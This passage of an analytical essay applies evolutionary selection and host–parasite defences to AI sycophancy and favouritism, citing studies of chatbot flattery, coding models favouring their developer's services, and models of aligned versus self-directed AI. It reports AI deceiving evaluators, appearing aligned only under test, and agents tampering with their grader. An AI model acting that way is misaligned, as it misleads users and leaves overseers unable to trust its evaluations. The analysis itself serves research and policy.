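| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI and Microsoft | +7.9 points | +18.2 points |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was biased against Google in single pieces of code but favoured it by 16.3 points as an agent. Showing the models documentation for the alternatives reduced the bias in some and increased it in others.

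Early choices also tended to last. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, Google services made up about 90 per cent of the choices in later files whose tasks didn't depend on the first. A human programmer might also use one supplier throughout to keep things simple, so this figure alone isn't evidence of favouritism. But it means that a small bias at the start can affect much of what a company pays for.

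An earlier study, *The Invisible Hand* (2025), found that models sometimes replaced the service in a user's existing code with another company's without being asked. This is harder to defend as a sensible default because the user had already chosen a service. Sixty per cent of participants in its human study worried that this bias could undermine their control over decisions.

This bias brings money to particular companies, unlike enthusiasm for AI in general. A model that sends customers to its developer's storage service helps pay for the next model, so market selection could favour the trait. The link to the model's own spread is still indirect. Eleven of the 20 kinds of task involved AI services, but most of these were specialised, such as translation or speech recognition, and only a few involved choosing a general language model.

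Catal and colleagues did not test why the bias exists. It may be a side effect of training, if a company's model saw more of that company's documentation. Selection would be a better explanation if managers compared versions of a coding model by how much customers then spent on the company's other services, and kept the version that led to the most spending. None of these studies shows that any company does this. Internal records of how companies choose between versions could settle the question.

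### Can competition protect users?

Competition also gives companies a reason to treat users well. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes when this works for a user who consults several AI models from providers whose aims all differ slightly from the user's. The user can still do about as well as with a perfectly aligned model if some weighted combination of the providers' aims matches the user's own.

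In the paper's example, a doctor consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose two companies each value the patient's health, but each also gains one unit if the doctor prescribes its drug. The average of their aims is the patient's health plus half a unit whichever drug the doctor chooses, so the half unit favours neither drug. Each company also has a reason to have its model reveal facts that the other company would prefer to leave out.

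Sycophancy may not cancel in this way. If both providers gain one unit whenever the user follows flattering advice, their average gain from flattery is still one unit, and adding a third provider with the same incentive doesn't help. The user needs at least one provider that gains from being frank. Collina and colleagues tested their condition partly by rewording one set of instructions 100 times, which would tend to scatter the models' errors. The 54 commercial models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested all erred in the same direction, towards the user.

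In another version of the theory, the user tries every model and signs up with the one that gives the best results. Competition pushes providers to serve the user well, but only if the user can tell which model did best. Someone who judges by how convincing the answers felt could pick the most flattering model.

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the theory to many users with different aims. Competition protects them under weaker conditions if providers can offer each user a different model. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the same information about a user that allows a better fit can also increase sycophancy. Neither theory includes sycophancy, and the formula that does has no competing models. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) treats which kinds of AI will win as an open question. It notes that one type of agent might beat another because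 consumers prefer it or because it exploits its rivals.

Business customers are the most likely to make competition work as the theory requires. A company can give two coding models the same hundred tasks and count how many each completes, so flattery gives neither model an advantage. In a blog post, Goedecke argues that this explains why OpenAI made GPT-4o more sycophantic than o3, which it designed for professional work. GPT-4o had to appeal to newcomers and people who wanted to chat, whereas flattery would have made o3 less useful to its customers. This is one observer's interpretation, but it fits the prediction that manipulation brings the least advantage where users soon discover mistakes.

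Businesses that judge models well may also improve the models everyone else uses, if developers build their consumer chatbots from the same weights. But a developer can instead train a frank model for businesses and a flattering one for the public, in which case the businesses' good judgement doesn't protect the public.

People can easily switch to another company's AI by opening a different app, though switching is harder if their AI companion or years of saved conversations are in the old one. A business may be able to replace a coding model in an afternoon, but if that model has written software that relies on its developer's storage, messaging and login services, the business may keep paying for those services long after it has found a better model.

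## When selection favours AI that benefits people

Selection can also make AI more helpful. If people can tell which models serve them well and give those models more money, chips and attention, helpful models will spread for the same reason that flattering ones might. People and AI would then both gain, as people and their gut bacteria do.

In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people to exist. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, turn this idea into a mathematical model and find that dependence leads to kind treatment only if people also direct their support to the AI that benefits them. They use the term "targeting accuracy" for how reliably people do this.

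### Aligned and self-directed instances

In their model, Lo and Zhao divide AI into equal units of computing power called instances, each big enough to run one copy of a standard AI model. Instances that inherit the same behaviour form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts between three months and a year.

A self-directed instance puts everything it earns into producing more instances, while an aligned instance spends part of its earnings on a service to people and so produces fewer. "Aligned" describes only what the instance does, not its goals. Lineages differ in the share of their instances that are aligned. To apply this to manipulation, we can treat frank advice that loses a chatbot a few users as the aligned action, and flattery that keeps them as the self-directed action.

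Occasionally a shock hits every instance at once, such as a flaw in their shared weights or a power failure. People then restore some instances, and a lineage may be able to restore others without human help. In generations without a shock, people may also reward instances with money, data or chips.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Probability of a shock in any one generation |
| c | Share of its earnings that an aligned instance spends on people |
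| s | Targeting accuracy: the probability that people support an aligned instance. They support a self-directed one with probability 1 − s |
| r | 2s − 1, the difference between those two probabilities |
| B | Reward to a supported instance in a normal generation, as a share of normal growth |
| hH | Extra instances that a supported instance leaves after a shock because people restore it |
| hA | Instances that each instance leaves after a shock without human help |
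| m | New instances that a self-directed instance produces in a normal generation, before any reward |

These symbols give the average number of instances that each kind leaves in the next generation.

| | After a shock | In a normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | s × hH + hA | m(1 − c + sB) |
| Self-directed | (1 − s) × hH + hA | m(1 + (1 − s)B) |

### Why shared benefits cannot favour alignment

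Helpful AI might make people richer, which would let them buy more AI. But if they spend the money on every kind of AI, helpful lineages gain no advantage over their rivals.

Suppose that the extra wealth raises every lineage's growth by 10 per cent, and that a fully aligned lineage spends 5 per cent of its earnings to produce it. The aligned lineage's growth is multiplied by 1.10 × 0.95, or 1.045, while a self-directed lineage's growth is multiplied by 1.10. Both grow faster than they would without the extra wealth, but the self-directed lineage increases relative to the aligned one in every generation because it free-rides on the aligned lineage's spending.

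Targeted support can reverse this. In a normal generation, an aligned instance gives up c but receives an average reward of sB, while a self-directed one receives only (1 − s)B. The difference between the rewards is rB, so alignment pays for itself in normal generations if

rB ≥ c

People also restore aligned instances more often after a shock. So when this condition holds and s is above one half, an aligned instance does better after a shock and at least as well the rest of the time, and selection favours a fully aligned lineage.

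Lo and Zhao compare the condition to Hamilton's rule, which biologists use to explain why animals help their relatives. Under that rule, helping can spread if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss. In their condition, targeting accuracy takes the place of relatedness. In both cases, helping spreads only if enough of the benefit goes to carriers of the helping trait.

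If alignment takes 5 per cent of an instance's earnings, a reward of 5 per cent is enough when targeting is perfect (s = 1). The reward has to be 6.25 per cent at s = 0.9 and 25 per cent at s = 0.6. At s = 0.5, when people support both kinds equally often, no reward is large enough.

The model also assumes that the two probabilities of support add up to 1, but they need not. People might support 90 per cent of aligned instances and 80 per cent of self-directed ones. The difference would then be only 0.1, and the reward would have to be 50 per cent. People who support most instances of both kinds therefore do little to favour the aligned ones.

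### Alignment as insurance

Selection can favour some alignment even if people give no rewards in normal generations (B = 0), because restoration after a shock works like insurance.

The simplest case has perfect targeting and a lineage that cannot restore itself. A fully self-directed lineage then grows fastest until the first shock, which wipes it out. A fully aligned lineage survives but grows more slowly in every normal generation. A lineage that mixes the two can beat both. If a share f of its instances is aligned, its growth is proportional to 1 − cf in a normal generation and to f after a shock. Growth compounds, so the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth, which depends on f through

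p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − cf)

This is highest at f = p/c. If shocks come in 2 per cent of generations (p = 0.02) and alignment takes 5 per cent of earnings (c = 0.05), selection favours a lineage in which 40 per cent of instances are aligned.

With imperfect targeting and some ability to recover without people, the same calculation gives

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r

Here f* is the share that selection favours, set to 0 if the formula gives less than 0 and to 1 if it gives more than 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is subtracted because self-directed instances are sometimes restored by mistake, and the third because the lineage can restore itself, which makes human help less valuable.

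The table gives the favoured share for the same values of p and c.

| Targeting accuracy (s) | Self-restoration relative to human restoration (hA/hH) | Favoured aligned share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Below about 0.775 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.03 |

When people are right 80 per cent of the time, the favoured share is only about a quarter of what it is at 90 per cent. The last row shows that the result also depends heavily on AI needing people, as today's models do. If a lineage could restore even a fifth as many instances as people could, most of the incentive would disappear.

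Rewards in normal generations have a stronger effect than rescue. At s = 0.9 with no self-restoration, a 3 per cent reward raises the favoured share from 0.28 to about 0.65, and a reward of just over 4 per cent raises it to 1.

### How much depends on the model's assumptions

Nobody knows realistic values for p and c. Lo and Zhao say that no record exists of shocks that match their definition, so they tried 400,000 combinations of values from illustrative ranges. With no rewards and no self-restoration, the favoured share was high enough for AI's benefits to people to outweigh its harms in 2.4 per cent of combinations. With a reward of 20 per cent, this rose to 36.4 per cent. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges and are not forecasts, but they suggest that rescue after rare failures is a weak incentive.

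The insurance argument also depends on each instance acting independently, so that a lineage can be 28 per cent aligned at any moment. But a developer's update may change all copies of a model at once. Lo and Zhao work out the extreme case, in which every instance in a lineage does the same thing in a given generation. Selection then favours either full alignment or none. With p = 0.02, c = 0.05 and no self-restoration, it favours full alignment only when targeting accuracy (s) is above about 0.925, so at s = 0.9 the favoured share falls from 0.28 to zero.

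The slowness of selection is a bigger problem for applying the model to chatbots. In one set of simulations, populations that started out mostly aligned took a median of 600 to 2,200 AI generations to come close to the share that selection favoured, or 300 to 1,100 years at two generations a year. Selection this slow would have little effect compared with retraining. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that their model leaves out the organisations that develop and deploy AI.

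The model is more useful for its account of incentives, because developers can respond to incentives much faster than selection acts. A company that sees customers rewarding frank advice has a reason to train for it now, without waiting for lineages of flattering models to die out.

### When people support what appeals to them

Manipulation can weaken these incentives by lowering targeting accuracy, though this is an inference from the model rather than one of its results. If a flattering chatbot persuades people that it has helped them, they will reward it and ask for its return, so their support will go to the wrong trait.

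Suppose people always support the AI they believe has benefited them, but misjudge 10 per cent of instances. Then s is 0.9 and the favoured share is 0.28. If better flattery raises their error rate to 25 per cent, s falls to 0.75 and the favoured share falls to zero. With equal numbers of each, people would still restore three aligned instances for every self-directed one, but that advantage would no longer make up for what the lineage loses by being aligned.

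Lo and Zhao consider AI that only appears aligned. They assume that it can mislead people during the tests that determine whether they deploy it, but not later, when people use their observations to decide what to support. A flattering chatbot may well mislead people at both stages, because it flatters the same people who decide whether to keep using it.

The model also assumes that s is at least one half, meaning that people support aligned instances at least as often as self-directed ones. If manipulation led people to support self-directed instances more often, aligned instances would do worse both after shocks and in normal generations, so selection would favour no alignment at all. The formula for f* doesn't apply in this case, because dividing by a negative r would wrongly make alignment appear to be doing well. Larger rewards would strengthen selection against alignment, because most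 of them would go to self-directed instances.

### How good are people at choosing?

People can learn to choose AI that benefits them, but they need the right information. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) ran a game in which each selector had 10 points and could invest them with one of two candidates. The chosen candidate received 30 points and returned as many as they liked. Before deciding, the selector could ask both candidates a question. Some candidates were bots running on GPT-4o. The bots returned 19 points on average, while the human candidates in the same groups returned 11.

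When the researchers did not reveal which candidates were bots, selectors made the best available choice in 57 per cent of rounds, compared with 68 per cent in groups without bots. Always picking the candidate who wrote the longer reply would have found the more generous candidate in 76 per cent of rounds, but even in the second half of the game selectors did so in only 63 per cent. They were giving human candidates credit for the bots' generosity.

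In other groups, an icon showed which candidates were bots. Selectors avoided the bots at first, then came to prefer them as they saw what each kind returned. This is encouraging, but the game made learning easy. After every round, selectors saw exactly how much both candidates would have given back, and the bots kept their promises more reliably than people did. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with their sister never sees how the quarrel would have gone if they had followed another chatbot's advice.

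Ratings from real users are less encouraging. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 interactions with Anthropic's Claude that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs, or in which they handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude.

Noticing the harm seems to have affected users' approval. Approval was above average among users who had clearly adopted false beliefs from Claude. It was well below average in conversations where users had acted, or judged something, against their own values, and many of those users expressed regret.

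These ratings do not measure s. Sharma and colleagues could not tell how the same people would have rated a better answer, and the data include only people who chose to give a rating. But the pattern matches Cheng and colleagues' experiments, in which people rated sycophantic replies more highly. It also suggests that targeting accuracy is lowest where the harm is hardest to see.

A developer's own reward model may do somewhat better than users' raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues took 360 artificial prompts that invited harmful answers of this kind, generated 32 answers to each, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best. This made harmful answers neither much more nor much less common, whereas users appeared to prefer them.

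### Who pays for careful choosing?

Checking whether an AI helps takes effort, and other people share the benefits. Lo and Zhao add this to their model by dividing humans into those who target their support at AI that helps people and those who support AI indiscriminately. If everyone gains equally from aligned AI, those who target bear an extra burden and leave fewer descendants, so targeting dies out and alignment disappears with it. If those who target keep some of the benefit, targeting can survive, but only if enough people already do it. Below that number, the incentive for AI to be aligned is too weak to make checking worthwhile.

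Lo and Zhao treat targeting as a trait that people inherit, which poorly describes how people choose chatbots. People can copy each other's habits within days, and one organisation can test a model on behalf of millions. But the incentive problem remains even without inheritance, because a user who spends an evening checking a chatbot's advice improves the market slightly for everyone and gets little of the benefit.

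### When deception adds to fitness

Harris shows why selection for real usefulness might still leave room for deception as models become more capable. In this model, AIs design their own successors, and people decide how much computing power each AI gets. That allocation is the AI's fitness, and it is the sum of two parts, one from genuine capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate the AI.

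Suppose capability can add up to 10 units of fitness and deception up to 2. A perfectly capable, honest AI scores 10, but an equally capable AI that also deceives its evaluators as well as possible scores 12. Harris proves that the population moves towards the maximum of both. Capability's larger contribution does not protect against deception, because an AI can have both.

The proof assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that each AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which then produces only exact copies of itself. Without locked copies, a lineage could lose its gains. The proof also assumes that capability and deception vary independently, so that more of one never means less of the other.

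That independence is the most doubtful condition. If an AI had to divide a fixed amount of effort between capability and deception, and each unit of effort added 10 through capability but only 2 through deception, selection would favour capability alone. Deception would also lose its advantage if developers usually caught it and withdrew the model, as Boudry argues they do. But a more capable AI may be better at deceiving people, which would strengthen Harris's conclusion. It is fairly plausible that capability and flattery can go together, since a model can write excellent code and still praise a bad business plan.

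Lo and Zhao show that punishing AI for failing to help people can backfire. In one example, being aligned reduces an AI's growth by 10 per cent, merely appearing aligned reduces it by 15 per cent, and evaluators misjudge one instance in ten. A penalty that cuts growth by 30 per cent favours genuine alignment, but one that cuts it by 90 per cent favours the appearance of alignment. This is because evaluators sometimes penalise aligned instances by mistake, but never penalise those that specialise in looking aligned.

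The example assumes that appearing aligned takes more resources than being aligned. If it takes fewer, no penalty in this model can make genuine alignment win. Appearing aligned may well take fewer resources for language models, since a reassuring answer may require much less checking than a correct one.

Harris proposes giving computing power to AIs according to objective criteria, such as their performance on a well-defined computational task, rather than human judgement where possible. Deceiving people would then bring no advantage. Harris accepts that AIs could still find ways to score well without doing what the designers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Lo and Zhao mention a case from a 2026 OpenAI evaluation, in which about 1,200 AI agents put much of their activity into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

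Objective criteria are also easiest to find in programming and mathematics, where flattery is already least useful. A computer can't check whether someone should leave their job or forgive their brother, and by the time the results of that decision are clear, the developer may have replaced the model that gave the advice.

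## How hosts resist manipulation, and what people can do

People who ask a chatbot for personal advice often can't check it in time, so users won't stop manipulation just by choosing carefully. Animals can't check whether a parasite is steering them either, but some have evolved defences. Those defences, and the ways they fail, suggest what to try with AI.

### Breeding copepods to resist a tapeworm

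Hafer-Hahmann tried to breed copepods that the tapeworm *S. solidus* could not manipulate, selecting them by how much an infected copepod's activity rose once the tapeworm larva was old enough to infect a fish. Copepods with the smallest rise were bred to form a resistant line, those with the largest rise a susceptible line, and randomly chosen ones a control line. Selection continued for three generations. The larvae always came from the same stored families of eggs, so only the hosts could evolve.

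As intended, activity rose more in the susceptible copepods than in the resistant ones. The control line fell in between and did not differ clearly from either. But much of the difference came from general activity levels. Susceptible copepods tended to move more than resistant ones at both stages of infection, and even when uninfected.

A difference in normal activity can look like resistance. Suppose a young larva holds every copepod down to moving 5 per cent of the time, an older larva lets it return to normal, and manipulation is scored as the difference between the two. A lively copepod that normally moves 35 per cent of the time scores 30, while a calm one that normally moves 25 per cent of the time scores 20. The calm copepod seems more resistant, although the larva controls both equally well. Hafer-Hahmann offers a similar explanation, that young larvae reduced activity effectively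 whatever the copepod's normal level, but older larvae were less effective at raising it.

Real resistance might have appeared with more time. The differences between uninfected copepods shrank after the first generation, and selection acted only on fathers, because females are too opaque to see the larvae inside them. Hafer-Hahmann also cites a study in which gammarids that had long lived with a manipulative worm were less affected by it than those from a population new to it. Still, when Hafer-Hahmann selected the worms instead of the hosts in a similar experiment, manipulation changed within a few generations.

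In people too, less exposure to manipulation can look like more resistance to it. Someone who cuts their chatbot use from two hours a day to one hears less flattery, but each compliment may sway them as much as before. To test whether they had become more resistant, a researcher would have to compare how they respond to flattering and tactful answers.

### Protecting users without changing what spreads

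De Roode and Lefèvre distinguish resistance, which prevents an infection or limits the parasite's growth, from tolerance, which reduces the harm without reducing the infection. Only resistance lowers the parasite's fitness. Termites, for example, resist a fungus by grooming one another, which can remove more than 80 per cent of its infectious spores.

The first American laws on companion chatbots mostly provide tolerance. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users, at least every three hours of continuous use, that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules on suicide and requires regular break reminders for users the company knows are minors.

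These rules may save lives, but a company can obey them and still keep whichever version of its chatbot people return to most. An early draft of the California bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging more use, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services that addressed companies' aims. The draft barred providers from making addiction or dependence a design goal, and from obstructing users who want to leave. A ban on certain goals comes closer to changing what selection favours, but it would be hard to enforce. A company could keep whichever version users return to most often, and so select for dependence without anyone there intending it. To detect this, regulators would need to see how the company compared its versions.

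### Four kinds of defence

In *Invisible Designers* (2019), Del Giudice suggests that parasites have shaped the evolution of animal brains, and sorts the possible defences into four kinds. A host can restrict access to its brain, make manipulation use more of the parasite's resources, make its internal signals more complex, or become more robust, so that its behaviour still works when a parasite gets through.

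These are hypotheses, since most of the features Del Giudice discusses also have other uses. Del Giudice also considers only parasites that interfere with the brain or hormones. That leaves out manipulation through sights and sounds, such as the cuckoo chick's, which is most like a chatbot's. The four kinds are therefore useful as a checklist for AI, but not as evidence of which measures will work.

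| Defence | Example in animals | What people can do about AI | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict access | A barrier between the blood and the brain | Limit chatbots' memory, minors' use and persona texts in training data | A chatbot agrees more with users it knows well, or a new model produces an old persona unprompted |
| Raise the cost | A brain that responds only to large amounts of a signal | Make developers pay for harm through liability and fines | Companies treat fines as a routine expense |
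| Make signals more complex | Behaviour that depends on several chemicals at once | Judge releases by several measures, including delayed ones and tests that engineers haven't seen | Approval rises while users' welfare falls |
| Add robustness | Several kinds of nerve cell that do the same job | Encourage outside advice, make switching easy and plan retirements | Users consult nobody else, or protests decide which models stay |

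Del Giudice also suggests why nobody has firmly established a case of a parasite that evolved to control human behaviour in a complex way. Large brains can support several layers of defence, and a parasite may be too small to overcome them all. This gives little reassurance about AI, because a language model does not have to fit inside the person it influences.

### Access: memory, minors and training data

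The blood-brain barrier has weak spots because some things have to get through. The parasite that causes sleeping sickness may enter the brain by exploiting the mechanism that lets immune cells in.

A chatbot's memory is a similar weak spot. It makes the chatbot more useful, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a profile of the user also made chatbots more prone to agree inappropriately. A developer could partly separate the two effects by letting the chatbot remember a user's allergies and deadlines, but withholding the user's opinions from it when they ask who was right in a quarrel.

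In October 2026, OpenAI added guidance on memory to its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. The revised document is organised around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

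*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the spec's advice that models should adapt to what they know about a user, but should not generalise too far from it or let it override the details of a request. Where possible, they should use it silently or naturally. This makes conversations smoother, but makes it harder for users to notice that an answer reflects opinions they expressed last month.

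KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI has dropped most of its detailed rules on style so that style can follow users' preferences more closely. This is harmless if a user prefers short answers, but it can do harm if they prefer praise.

Minors may need stricter limits, such as no long-term memory and no romantic personas. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) mentions that the company has separate principles for users under 18. Any such limit depends on knowing who is a minor, and a child can give a false age.

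Developers can also remove persona texts, such as the seeds and manifestos that Lopez collected, from their training data. A filter for mentions of spirals would miss a text that evokes the same persona in other words. It is better to check whether the finished model produces the persona without being prompted.

Some hosts also use decoys. Several kinds of bacteria attach to human cells by binding to a particular molecule on the cell surface. Certain white blood cells carry a lookalike of that molecule and swallow bacteria that bind to it. A developer could similarly use test accounts with profiles that make the user seem gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot saved its harmful encouragement for users like these, so ordinary tests missed it.

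Decoys do not work forever, because selection favours bacteria that bind to the real molecule and avoid the lookalike. Similarly, if a developer penalises only the flattery that its test accounts catch, training may favour a model that flatters real users but not the test accounts.

### Cost: liability and fines

A parasite that controls its host by releasing a chemical has to make enough of it. Del Giudice suggests that hosts may have evolved to need larger amounts, for example by having fewer receptors for the chemical. The host then has to make more of the chemical for its own signals too, but it is usually so much larger than the parasite that it can easily do so.

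This defence is weak against manipulators such as the jewel wasp, which is nearly as large as the cockroach it attacks. Its size lets it make plenty of the chemicals that subdue the cockroach, and it injects them straight into the brain.

Flattery takes a language model no extra computation, but fines and lawsuits could make it expensive for developers. New York can fine a company up to $15,000 a day for breaking its law, or about $5.5 million a year. That is small for a large developer, since developing a leading AI system costs hundreds of millions. California's law lets people harmed by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, so the total grows with the number of people harmed.

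State governments have also sued. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general followed on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The eight attorneys general allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for different ages.

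Lawsuits are likely to do more about severe harm than about ordinary flattery. A family can show a court a transcript in which a chatbot encouraged a delusion. Someone who stayed too long in a failing business because a chatbot kept praising it would have trouble proving that the praise was the reason.

A penalty can also change the form that manipulation takes. Parasites seem to have responded to signals that were hard to produce by getting hosts to make the chemicals themselves, as *Toxoplasma* does when it increases dopamine production in infected brain cells. If courts punished only false statements, a chatbot could avoid making any and still ask leading questions until the user reached a flattering conclusion on their own. The penalties would then reduce false statements without improving users' judgement.

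### Complexity: more than one measure of success

Simple signals are easy to imitate. An injection of serotonin is enough to make a healthy gammarid behave as if it carried a manipulative worm. *Toxoplasma* can make rats approach the smell of cats, but raising their dopamine does not, and may make them more cautious. Del Giudice cites a mathematical model in which the time a parasite needs to break a host's code rises steeply as the code becomes more complex.

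A product test that looks only at return visits is easy to exploit, because it favors anything that brings people back. A company could also check a chatbot's accuracy on questions with known answers, and ask users months later how its advice turned out.

How the company combines these measures matters too. Suppose a new version gains 10 points on approval and loses 4 on users' later welfare. The average rises by 3 points, so a company that went by the average would release the new version, while a company that rejected any version with a lower score on either measure would not.

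Many hormones work in timed pulses, and a steady high level can have less effect than a few brief ones, so a parasite would have to get the timing right as well as the amount. A company can likewise survey users at unpredictable times, which makes it harder for a model to do well just by pleasing people at the end of a conversation. Del Giudice also speculates that animals of the same species may use slightly different signals, so that a trick that works on one fails on another. Outside testers could vary their tests in the same way by writing new questions for each release and keeping them secret from the engineers who train the model.

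More complex systems also have more ways to fail. If a test has ten measures, managers who want to release a model can probably find a few that favor release, so they should decide before the test what each result would mean.

In March 2026, OpenAI said it intended to optimise responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". To keep this commitment, the company has to know which time is beneficial, and it cannot learn this from ratings or return visits. The October version of the Model Spec adds a related principle for the models. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI writes that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need its abilities. The model should consider how a person would respond if given relevant information or more time to think, but should not decide for them.

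A written principle can't guarantee the behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, partly because training can accidentally teach something that conflicts with it. The company has published tests of how well its models follow the Spec, and says the results show broad improvement over time. Some of that improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules. The tests cover the whole Spec, so a better overall result doesn't show that the commitment on engagement has made models less manipulative.

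### Robustness: limiting the damage

Even good defences sometimes fail, so it helps to have a backup. The roundworm *C. elegans* has three types of nerve cell that help it avoid heat, and it can still avoid heat damage after losing one type. A person who consults a friend or a professional as well as a chatbot has a similar backup. A second chatbot may add little, since all the models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested leaned towards the user's existing view.

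Letting users take their saved conversations to a rival company would make it easier to leave a chatbot that has served them badly, because they would no longer fear losing those conversations. But the same text can re-create a persona in the new model, so switching companies may not free them from the persona.

Planning a model's retirement in advance makes it harder for people's attachment to keep the model in use. OpenAI first removed GPT-4o without notice and restored it within days. The second time, it gave two weeks' notice and kept to the date. If a developer announced a model's retirement date at release, people would have time to prepare, and protests would have less influence on the decision. The benefit would be small if the developer then trained the replacement the same way.

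Developers can also correct a model when its behaviour drifts. Biological systems do this through negative feedback, in which a change in one direction triggers a response in the other. Very strong feedback resists slow changes well, but it can make a system unstable when conditions change quickly. A developer that reacts to every wave of complaints could swing between a model that is too flattering and one that is too cold. Measuring users' welfare over longer periods would help it avoid overcorrecting.

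Users can defend themselves in advance by discounting a chatbot's praise. Del Giudice describes a hypothetical animal that evolves low serotonin because a common parasite raises it. The animal behaves normally when infected but has too little serotonin when uninfected. In the same way, someone who discounts all praise will underrate their good ideas when the praise is sincere. The parasite may also evolve to raise serotonin even more, and a chatbot selected for approval might likewise have to praise people more strongly to get the same response.

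### Bed nets and subtler flattery

A defence can also increase the advantage of manipulation. Cator, Lynch and colleagues (2014) predict in *Alterations in mosquito behaviour by malaria parasites* that bed nets used against malaria could do this. The parasite needs time to mature in a mosquito before it can infect a person. Until then, an infected mosquito is less likely to look for blood, and afterwards it bites more. Avoiding early bites helps the parasite because feeding is dangerous and the parasite dies if the mosquito does.

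In experimental huts in Tanzania, feeding killed about 25 per cent of mosquitoes each night without insecticide-treated nets and about 50 per cent with them. Suppose the parasite takes four feeding cycles to mature and mosquitoes die only when they feed. Without nets, a mosquito that feeds every time has a 32 per cent chance (0.75⁴) of surviving until the parasite matures. One that skips all four feeds is certain to survive, so its parasite is about three times as likely to mature. With nets, the feeding mosquito's chance falls to about 6 per cent (0.5⁴), and the parasite's advantage from skipped feeds rises to 16-fold.

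Nets still protect people. Cator and colleagues cite a study in Tanzania that linked ordinary nets to a 4.2-fold fall in infectious bites and insecticide-treated nets to a further 4.6-fold fall. But nets may favour the parasites that manipulate mosquitoes most, and so become less effective over time.

This is a prediction from a model, and nobody in the study observed the parasites evolving. The mosquito's behaviour may also be its own response to infection, or a side effect, rather than manipulation. If manipulation has no downside for the parasite, selection should already have made it as strong as it can be, so nets would make little difference.

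Screening a chatbot for obvious flattery could have a similar effect. Suppose a company tests three versions and releases the one that retains the most users. After a month, 50 per cent of users still use a frank version, 52 per cent a subtly flattering one and 55 per cent one that gushes. The company would release the gushing version, or the subtly flattering one if it screened out only gushing praise. Users may be better off with the screen, but they still don't get the frank version. If the company tests only for gushing, it will also believe it has solved the problem. Douglas's prediction that suppressing Spiral Personas would produce subtler ones follows the same reasoning.

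The company can respond by improving its screen before each release, which is easier than replacing millions of bed nets. But as long as it chooses versions by how often users return, any flattery the screen misses will keep its advantage. It would do better to choose the version whose advice turned out best from those that pass the screen. If that takes too long to measure, it could pick one of the passing versions at random. Subtle flattery would then gain nothing from the product test, but the company would also lose any real improvements the test might have found.
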